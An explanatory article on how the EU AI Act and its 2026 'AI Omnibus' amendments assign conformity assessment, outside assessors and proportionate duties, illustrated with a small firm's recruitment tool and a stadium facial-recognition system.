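# Outside checks and proportionate duties for AI under EU law

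## How EU law has AI systems checked, and what proportionality means

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for systems that can do serious harm, and places few requirements on most other software. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A smaller set falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank that scores loan applicants.

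Under EU law, who checks that companies meet these duties varies from case to case. The maker of a CV-sorting tool checks the tool itself, while the maker of a surgical robot usually needs a certificate from an independent body. The European Commission supervises the companies behind the largest AI models, and other EU laws add checks for banks, insurers and big online platforms. Under the principle of proportionality, each duty or check must suit its aim and go no further than that aim requires.

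In the summer of 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act and moved its most important deadlines. Guides from 2024 or 2025 are therefore often wrong about dates and about several articles.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

The AI Act uses the same method as EU product-safety law, which has governed toys, lifts and medical devices for decades. Legislators write the requirements in general terms, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer, sometimes with an independent body, assesses the product before sale and puts the CE mark on it. Public authorities monitor products on the market and can order dangerous ones to be withdrawn.

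For AI, the full procedure covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act (such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking), or if it belongs to a product covered by a law in Annex I and meets certain further conditions. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, write instructions for deployers and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure for how accurate a CV-sorting tool, for example, has to be. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which means written policies and procedures for compliance.

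Harmonised standards should fill that gap. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write them at the Commission's request. Pouget's *Standard Setting* describes their function as turning requirements that are at times vague into concrete technical ones. A standard gains legal weight once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A provider who follows it is then presumed to conform with the matching legal requirement, and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, public authorities have to disprove compliance. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow them must demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

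Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practice in AI governance. But the approach comes from product law, and it fits awkwardly when a standard would have to settle a question of rights. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but a technical committee has no special standing to decide how large a gap a hiring tool may show between the rejection rates of men and women.

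Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale or first use, whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider does the whole assessment itself by verifying its quality management system, examining its technical documentation and signing a declaration. The alternative involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. In both cases the provider affixes the CE mark, in digital form if the system is pure software. A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part by checking for an identification number next to the mark.

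Once a system is on the market, the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, takes over. It can demand documents, test systems and order their withdrawal. Providers must keep monitoring their systems in use and report serious incidents, meaning malfunctions that lead to harms such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. For some systems, the AI Office, part of the Commission, does the authority's job. The AI Omnibus gave it sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

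This scheme does not cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. These models undergo no conformity assessment and carry no CE mark. Their providers must give documentation to the authorities and to their customers. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm in the EU, its provider must also evaluate it and reduce its dangers, among other duties. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply.

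### Who the outside assessors are

Apart from the provider, five kinds of assessor appear in the cases EU law covers. A notified body assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. An external evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a general-purpose model for systemic risk at the request of the model's provider. An expert appointed by the Commission examines a model or system on the Commission's behalf. A platform auditor reports once a year on whether a very large online platform or search engine meets its duties under the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. A public supervisor, such as a market surveillance authority or a banking regulator, acts under its own legal powers and needs no contract with the company.

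A company usually chooses and pays its own notified body, external evaluator and platform auditor. Supervisors and the Commission's experts have no such tie to the company, but they mostly get involved after the system is already in use.

### What proportionality requires

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action may not exceed what the objectives of the Treaties require. The Court of Justice set out the test for proportionality in its 1990 *Fedesa* judgment, which concerned a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that the authority has to choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. Finally, the burden it imposes must not be excessive relative to the aim.

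The Court applies this test leniently to legislation that involves political and economic choices, striking it down only if it is manifestly inappropriate. A company that wanted the AI Act annulled as disproportionate would have a poor case, but it would have a better one against a particular fine or demand for its data.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights governs limits on Charter rights. Companies can rely on it too, since the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others.

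The AI Omnibus contains a worked example. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In recital 14, the legislators accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that the interference is narrow. The ban on intimate images does not cover unrealistic depictions, images of people who consented, or edits that do not increase nudity or explicitness. A provider whose system has some other purpose need only take "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators were assessing their own law, and in a single paragraph, but they followed the steps a court would.

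Lawyers also use proportionality to interpret unclear duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how model providers should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. It takes account of both proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The two principles can conflict, because proportionality favours the reading that burdens the company less, while *effet utile* favours the one under which the duty achieves something.

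### Risk, size and the limits of a demand

In AI law the word "proportionate" turns up in three settings, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

The AI Act scales duties to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry the duties described above. The third covers systems with mainly transparency duties, under which people should know that they are talking to a machine and deployers must label deepfakes. Most AI falls into the fourth level and carries almost no duties under the Act. Article 4 does apply to every provider and deployer, but since the AI Omnibus it requires only that they take measures to support their staff's understanding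 of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level of understanding.

The levels have exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the use appears in Annex III. It must record its assessment and enter the system in a public EU database. The AI Omnibus made that entry "more proportionate" by deleting two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the lighter duty means the public no longer sees the provider's reasons.

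Some duties also vary with the size of the company. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) get relief, such as a simplified form for technical documentation, and since July 2026 so do small mid-caps, the next class up by staff numbers and finances. Scaling duties by size can conflict with scaling them by risk, because a firm of ten people can sell a hiring tool that rejects a hundred thousand applicants. Article 17(2) therefore allows a provider's quality management to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, but the provider must still maintain the rigour and level of protection its system requires.

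Proportionality also applies when an authority or assessor seeks information or access. Article 75a, new in 2026, gives the AI Office several powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can send a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, though a misleading answer can bring a fine. It can demand the same information by formal decision, in which case an incomplete answer is also punishable. It can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Because proportionality favours the least onerous suitable measure, a company can argue against an inspection if a written request would have been enough.

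Where national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, Article 75a(4) divides the review between courts. The national judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask how serious the suspected breach is. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision, so a company that thinks an inspection is unnecessary must challenge it there, probably after the inspection has taken place.

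Private assessors also face limits. For example, a notified body may access the trained model itself only after other reasonable means of verification have failed.

### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The Official Journal text of the AI Omnibus dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and signature to 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service with updates to October 2026, instead puts adoption on 29 May. The final steps were hurried because the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August, six days after the regulation entered into force.

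| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models and governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
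| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products in Annex I |

The rules for Annex III systems were thus delayed by sixteen months and those for Annex I systems by twelve. The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

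The later dates also widen an exemption. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date, it may keep selling identical units without any assessment. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk duties as long as its design does not change significantly, whereas a rival launched that December must comply from the first day. Since providers update most AI products often, the scope of the exemption will largely depend on how strictly authorities interpret "significantly". For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

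### Why the dates moved, and where the standards stand

The legislators explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the AI Omnibus. Standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the legislators thought justified.

The record supports them on the delays. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. That month, Euronews (2025) quoted the two bodies as expecting the work to run into 2026. The Commission renewed its request in June 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the earlier date would have left only two months for the work. The Commission was also behind with its own work. It had until 2 February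 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that it would miss that date, when several member states had yet to name an enforcement body.

One standard, EN 18286, has since been finished. It covers the quality management system under Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed those on risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts. Three months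 later, the Parliament's researchers still counted only one finished standard. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their providers to the Code of Practice, which creates no presumption of conformity.

The other standards may not be ready in time. EN 18286 was about to enter its public enquiry, when outsiders can comment on a draft, in late October 2025, and the Commission cited it close to a year later. The German standards institute DIN (2026) opened its enquiry on the risk management draft on 11 September 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite that standard around September 2027, roughly three months before the Annex III duties begin. That would leave providers very little time to rebuild their procedures around it. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are delayed again.

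To speed up the work, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a draft that does well at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the step exceptional and temporary, and adds that comments on such drafts will wait for the next version. Some first editions may therefore be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Outsiders also have trouble following the work because DIN charges from €173.40 for a copy of the risk management draft. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

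The state of the standards also affects who needs an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also covered all the requirements for high-risk systems by applying harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission writes as a substitute. EN 18286 covers none of these requirements, because it deals with quality management, which belongs to a different part of the Act. Until more standards appear, manufacturers who want to assess themselves may have to use a notified body.

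## A recruitment tool from a small company: self-assessment and lighter duties

Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers of recruitment software assess their own systems through internal control, without a notified body, whether or not the standards are ready. One invented example is a firm of 30 people with a yearly turnover of €4 million. Its software reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the employer a ranked list. The firm built the software on a large language model licensed from another company. It will start selling the software in early 2028, a few weeks after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

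### Why the tool is high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The firm can't avoid this classification by wording its contracts carefully, because under Article 3(12) a system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's advertising and sales statements. If the firm's website promises "your five best candidates", the tool counts as one intended to evaluate candidates.

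To use the exemption in Article 6(3), the firm would need more than a claim that its tool poses no significant risk. According to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system must also meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, they would cover tools for jobs like these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format or finding duplicate applications;
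- an improvement to work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of an interview report;
- the detection of patterns in earlier decisions, such as a warning that one recruiter rejects older applicants unusually often, as long as the tool doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as translating foreign diplomas.

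The firm would probably argue that its list only prepares a decision that the recruiter then makes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, make that hard to argue. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they mean that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. Even if a person makes the final choice, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. In *When does AI become "high-risk"?*, BRCC expects authorities to look at how much influence a system has in practice, for instance whether employers systematically rely on its scores. Employers probably would rely on this firm's list, since a recruiter with 400 applications has little reason to open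 the one ranked 300th.

Even if the firm won that argument, the tool would stay high-risk, because Article 6(3) never exempts a listed system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A score for how well someone suits a job fits that definition closely. The firm could not avoid the rule by arguing that the profiling is harmless or has little effect on the decision.

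The firm could still sell a CV formatter as a separate product outside the high-risk class if it recorded its reasons and registered the formatter. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can re-examine such a classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the high-risk duties.

### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which is about half a page long, requires the provider to verify three things. Most of the work is preparing them.

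The firm begins with its quality management system, which must meet Article 17. The article lists thirteen elements, including a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management, incident reporting and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. In a firm of 30 people, one person may handle several of these, but the system must include all thirteen.

Next, the firm examines its technical documentation to check whether the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. This is the hardest part for a hiring tool. Article 9(8) requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the firm chooses both. It might decide beforehand that women's share of the top tenth of the list can be no more than five percentage points below their share of all applicants. A less careful firm could choose fifteen points, but it would risk trouble under equal-treatment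 law.

To test for bias by ethnicity or disability, the firm needs sensitive data about real people. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus inserted, allows the firm to use such data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to them. Read literally, that last condition prevents the firm from giving the same data to an outside tester who wants to repeat the analysis.

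The firm also depends on the supplier of its language model, since it cannot document by itself how the supplier trained the model. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between them on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. This duty, which the AI Omnibus reworded, exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. But the Act doesn't make the two sides' bargaining power more equal, and a supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate with each of them.

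Finally, the firm verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. This should catch the common case in which engineers changed the product after the documentation was written.

If all three checks succeed, the firm draws up the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, which a named person signs. In it, the firm states on its sole responsibility that the tool complies with the Act and, because the tool processes personal data, with EU data protection law. The firm must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It then adds a digital CE mark and registers itself and the tool in the public EU database. The entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. It requires no official approval, and the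 firm can now start selling.

So far, the Act hasn't required anyone outside the firm to look at the tool. The firm may hire a consultant, but the report has no legal standing as a conformity assessment. The firm also judges for itself whether a later update is a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. An update counts if it changes the tool's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the firm did not plan for it in the first assessment. A firm that describes its future changes broadly enough at the start may therefore rarely have to repeat the assessment.

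### What EN 18286 covers

The firm can already use a harmonised standard, EN 18286, for the first of these checks. It sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, and gives guidance on meeting them. CEN-CENELEC designed it for every sector. The firm would have to write down how it handles each element in Article 17 and be able to show that its staff work that way.

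CEN-CENELEC announced the standard as published on 30 July 2026, although the European Parliament's researchers put its publication in October. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal that October, in what Digital Policy Alert lists as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation gave the firm's quality system a presumption of conformity.

That presumption doesn't cover the ranking itself. A firm can have good testing procedures and still sell a tool that ranks women too low, and the standards for data quality and accuracy are not finished. Some vendors also advertise certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that these certificates do not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the standard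 concerns the organisation and not the individual system.

### Relief for smaller companies

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. Both definitions come from Commission recommendations. They include the staff and turnover of companies that control the firm or that the firm controls, so a large group can't get the relief by placing its hiring tool in a small subsidiary.

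The legislators included small mid-caps in 2026 because, according to recital 6 of the AI Omnibus, these companies struggle with administrative burdens much as SMEs do. They also wanted to ease the transition for growing companies that lose their SME status.

Both classes may supply their technical documentation in simplified form under Article 11(1). A company that chooses this must use the Commission's form. Notified bodies must accept that form, which matters to small companies whose products need an outside assessor. The form has to cover all the elements in Annex IV, and the file must still demonstrate that the system complies, so the firm saves time on drafting but has to run the same tests.

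The quality system under Article 17(2) works similarly. A 30-person firm doesn't need a compliance department or an internal audit team, and its procedures can be short. But the number of test applications it needs depends on how small a bias it has to detect, not on how many people it employs.

Article 63 goes further and lets some providers meet certain elements of the quality system in a simplified way. Until 2026, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use this relief. The AI Omnibus extended it to all SMEs, but not to small mid-caps. The provider must have no partner or linked enterprises, which generally excludes a firm if another company owns 25% or more of it. If a staffing agency bought 30% of the invented firm, the firm could lose the relief even if it remained an SME. A venture capital fund with the same stake would normally not count as a partner, so most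 start-ups keep the relief. Article 63 leaves every other duty in place, including risk management, data quality and incident reporting.

Article 62 requires notified bodies to set fees that reflect the size and needs of small providers, but this does not help the firm, which pays no such fee. It may benefit more from an AI regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system under an agreed plan. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing, and a participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act. A few months in a sandbox would be the closest the firm could get to an official check before launch, but places will be limited.

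### The maximum fine

Article 99 sets each ceiling on fines as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to SMEs and small mid-caps. The table compares the firm with a small mid-cap turning over €120 million and a large company turning over €2 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling in Article 99 | The firm | Small mid-cap | Large company |
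|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 | €8.4 million | €140 million |
| Provider's duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 | €3.6 million | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 | €1.2 million | €20 million |

These are maximums, and an authority must keep each fine proportionate to the breach. The top row could apply to the firm if it added a feature that infers applicants' emotions in video interviews. The Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes, and the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extend "workplace" to recruitment.

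Under the rule, the maximum fine jumps when a company outgrows its size category. Before the AI Omnibus, a company with a turnover of €50 million faced a maximum of €1.5 million for breaching a provider's duties while it was an SME, and €15 million once it was not. The jump now comes later and is smaller. At a turnover of €150 million, the maximum rises from €4.5 million to €15 million when the company stops being a small mid-cap.

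### Which forms and guidelines exist

The guidelines on high-risk classification are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, and the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the general part, is not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It refers to forthcoming guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

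The firm will need those more urgently than the guidelines on classification, because its classification is hardly in doubt. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template. Article 11 sets no deadline for the simplified documentation form. A small provider can provide simplified documentation only on that form, so the relief has no practical value until the Commission issues it.

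### Why the legislators chose self-assessment

The legislators limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", mainly because professional certifiers knew product safety, while the risks of a hiring or credit-scoring system are of a different kind (AI Act, Recital 125). They made biometric systems the only exception among the uses in Annex III. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also said that auditors' expertise was "only now being accumulated". It wanted to combine internal checks before sale with strong enforcement afterwards.

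Cost also played a part. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Parliament and the Council changed the requirements before adopting the Act, so these estimates are now of historical interest. They also left out the largest cost for a newcomer, which is setting up a quality management system. The study behind the impact assessment estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

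By those figures, a new quality system could cost the invented firm more than the €120,000 fine it risks by not having one. Article 17(2) should lower the cost for a firm of this size, and EN 18286 may also help, but a manager who looked only at fines could still conclude that compliance costs more than it saves.

### The objection that providers mark their own work

Critics objected to self-assessment from the start. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the application of EU data protection law, asked for outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. A provider has an interest in passing its own product, and under internal control it chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough.

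Autischer and colleagues offer some evidence on how this works in practice. They studied the emotion recognition system from RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The developers no longer maintained the software, so the researchers rebuilt its neural network. They assessed the system with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, repaired the faults they found and assessed it again. Because time was short, they covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

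The first assessment revealed a serious fault. The original model sorted faces into four emotions with about 54% accuracy, which looked mediocre but usable on paper. In testing, however, the researchers found that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it gave all four emotions equal probability. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the options, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The documentation had reported mainly accuracy, and nothing in it indicated this problem. The original data also had no record of age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

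After the repairs, accuracy reached 68%, above the target of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The researchers had also changed the set of images, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gain or at least makes its size unclear. Confidence well above accuracy can also be a sign of overconfidence, but the assessment didn't cover this.

The researchers passed the system on fairness, although its accuracy differed between groups. Accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.9 points. The researchers called both gaps acceptable without stating a limit. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 46%, against more than 68% for younger people. The researchers reported this openly and wrote that other uses would require a solution, but they had found no more training data for this age group, and elderly people were not the installation's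 main audience.

This is a single case, and the assessors were academics who published their code and had no product to sell. It still supports both sides, because self-assessment led them to improve the model a good deal but also let them excuse the largest gap they found. A firm with a launch date and investors would have stronger reasons to excuse such a gap. The researchers don't present their result as conformity with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it doesn't replace the legal procedure. Emotion recognition also counts as biometrics, where a provider can't always rely on internal control.

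### Checks after the sale, and the power to extend outside assessment

Defenders of the system reply that outside checks back up self-assessment. A market surveillance authority can demand the firm's documentation for ten years, see its training and test data and, if other means prove insufficient, its source code. The firm therefore has to write its documentation knowing that an outsider may read it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation. Since the AI Omnibus, they do so through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

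This works only if an authority has a reason to look. Employers must tell applicants that they use a high-risk system, and applicants can complain or ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern across thousands, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed for years. Reading the file may not reveal the bias either. The researchers found the weakness in the RIOT model only when they tested the model itself, and an authority would need the staff and time to do the same.

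The authority's strongest sanction is probably an order to withdraw the tool from the market, which could force a company with one product to close. The threat of withdrawal restores some of the deterrence lost through the low ceiling on fines, although an authority may hesitate to use such a drastic measure on a small employer.

If self-assessment turns out badly, the Commission can change the rule without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it require all or part of the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body, for any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, and Parliament or the Council can block the change. Capacity would be an obstacle because notified bodies are designated for particular types of AI system, and according to recital 43 of the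 AI Omnibus, the list of types currently includes only biometric systems from Annex III. Before anyone could certify a hiring tool, the Commission would have to add a code for such tools, and assessors would have to show they are competent to judge them.

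## Facial recognition: when an outside assessor is required and who may act as one

The AI Act can require an outside assessor for biometric systems that fall under point 1 of Annex III. That point covers remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, and emotion recognition.

A hypothetical company sells remote biometric identification to football clubs. Its software compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned supporters and alerts a steward when it finds a match. Visitors don't have to do anything to be scanned. At some other grounds, season-ticket holders scan a card and a camera confirms that the card is theirs. That system isn't high-risk under point 1, which excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity. The clubs also need a legal basis under data protection law, because the AI Act doesn't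 itself authorise anyone to scan faces.

### The rule in Article 43(1)

The company may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, to show that its software meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 for high-risk systems. Otherwise it must follow Annex VII, under which a notified body assesses its quality management system and technical documentation.

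| Situation | Who assesses |
|---|---|
| No harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available | Notified body |
| A standard exists, but the provider has applied only part of it or none | Notified body |
| Common specifications exist in place of a standard, but the provider has not applied them | Notified body |
| The Commission has published the standard with a restriction | Notified body, for the restricted part only |
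| The provider has applied the standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |

Article 43(3), on AI in regulated products, refers to standards "covering all requirements", but Article 43(1) lacks those words, which leaves a gap. If the Commission had cited standards on risk management and logging but none on accuracy, the company could argue that it had applied every standard that existed and was therefore allowed to assess itself.

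That argument is weak. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. When part of a standard is restricted, a notified body is already required for that part, so it would be odd if none were required when there is no standard. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page also describes a notified body as compulsory where the provider has not fully applied the standards. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), presents the choice the same way. They work for DAkkS, the German public body that checks whether testing and certification firms are competent.

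### Three versions of the case

If the company launches in December 2027 and the Commission has cited no further standards by then, it needs a notified body. EN 18286 does not change this because it covers only quality management. The same would apply to the emotion recognition model that Autischer and colleagues repaired if a company sold it for a high-risk use.

In a second version, the Commission has cited the whole set of standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists separate drafts on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, with one more for logging, transparency and human oversight. The company follows all of them except the draft on data quality, because it bought its training photographs from a broker who kept poor records. That omission makes Annex VII compulsory, and Article 43(1) does not confine the notified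 body to the missing part. The check is narrower only when the Commission has excluded part of a standard. If it cited the accuracy standard but excluded the clause on poor lighting, for instance, a notified body would have to check only that clause.

Finally, if the company has applied every standard in full, it can assess itself. It might still pay for a notified body, because a cautious club would like to see an identification number next to the CE mark. The company itself decides whether it has applied the standards in full. It must list them in its declaration of conformity, but no outsider checks the list before sale.

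### Why new standards mean fewer outside checks

Compulsory outside assessment will therefore become less common as the standards bodies finish the standards. If twenty companies sold facial recognition in the EU before any of the standards existed, all twenty would need a certificate, but none would need one once the full set was available if they all followed it.

Without a standard, a provider must decide for itself what an "appropriate level" of accuracy means for a face-matching system, so the law requires an outside check of that decision. A detailed standard leaves the provider less to decide. The rule also gives companies a reason to adopt the standards, which are otherwise voluntary, because doing so can spare them a notified body's fees and questions.

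Facial recognition is just as dangerous after the Commission cites a standard. A wrong match can still get someone turned away from a stadium or arrested. Much will depend on how specific the standards are. If the accuracy standard only requires a provider to measure error rates for different groups and set its own limits, the provider will make the same judgement as before, but no one will review it.

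The Commission can't easily reverse this effect. Its power under Article 43(6) to extend the notified body procedure applies to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as recruitment, but not to those in point 1, which include facial recognition. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to make outside assessment permanent for facial recognition. However, when the Commission cites a standard, it could restrict the part it considers too loose, which would keep a notified body involved in that part.

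### When the customer is a police force

A company that follows Annex VII can normally choose any notified body in the EU. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For national police forces, that authority is the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

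A police force would mostly buy software that searches recorded footage, because the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with a few narrow exceptions. If the stadium company adapted its product for this purpose, it would have to submit the adapted product to the authority. Article 43(1) has no separate rule for a product that both clubs and police will use. The authority would probably have to assess that product too, because police are among the intended users.

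Having a public authority assess police software avoids the commercial tie between a company and a private assessor, and it keeps details of police methods within a public body. But it also creates a different conflict of interest, because the authority must later enforce the law against software it approved. If it finds a serious fault, it might have to admit that its own certificate was wrong.

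The arrangement also does not guarantee that an outsider examines police software before use. It is part of the Annex VII procedure, so a company that has applied all the standards in full can instead choose internal control and sell facial recognition to the police based on its own assessment.

### The AI Office's part

Article 75(1e), which the AI Omnibus added, makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment that Article 43 requires before the sale of a system the Office supervises. One example is facial recognition that a large AI developer builds on its own general-purpose model. In practice the rule will apply almost only to biometric systems, because national authorities remain in charge of regulated products even if the maker built the AI on its own model.

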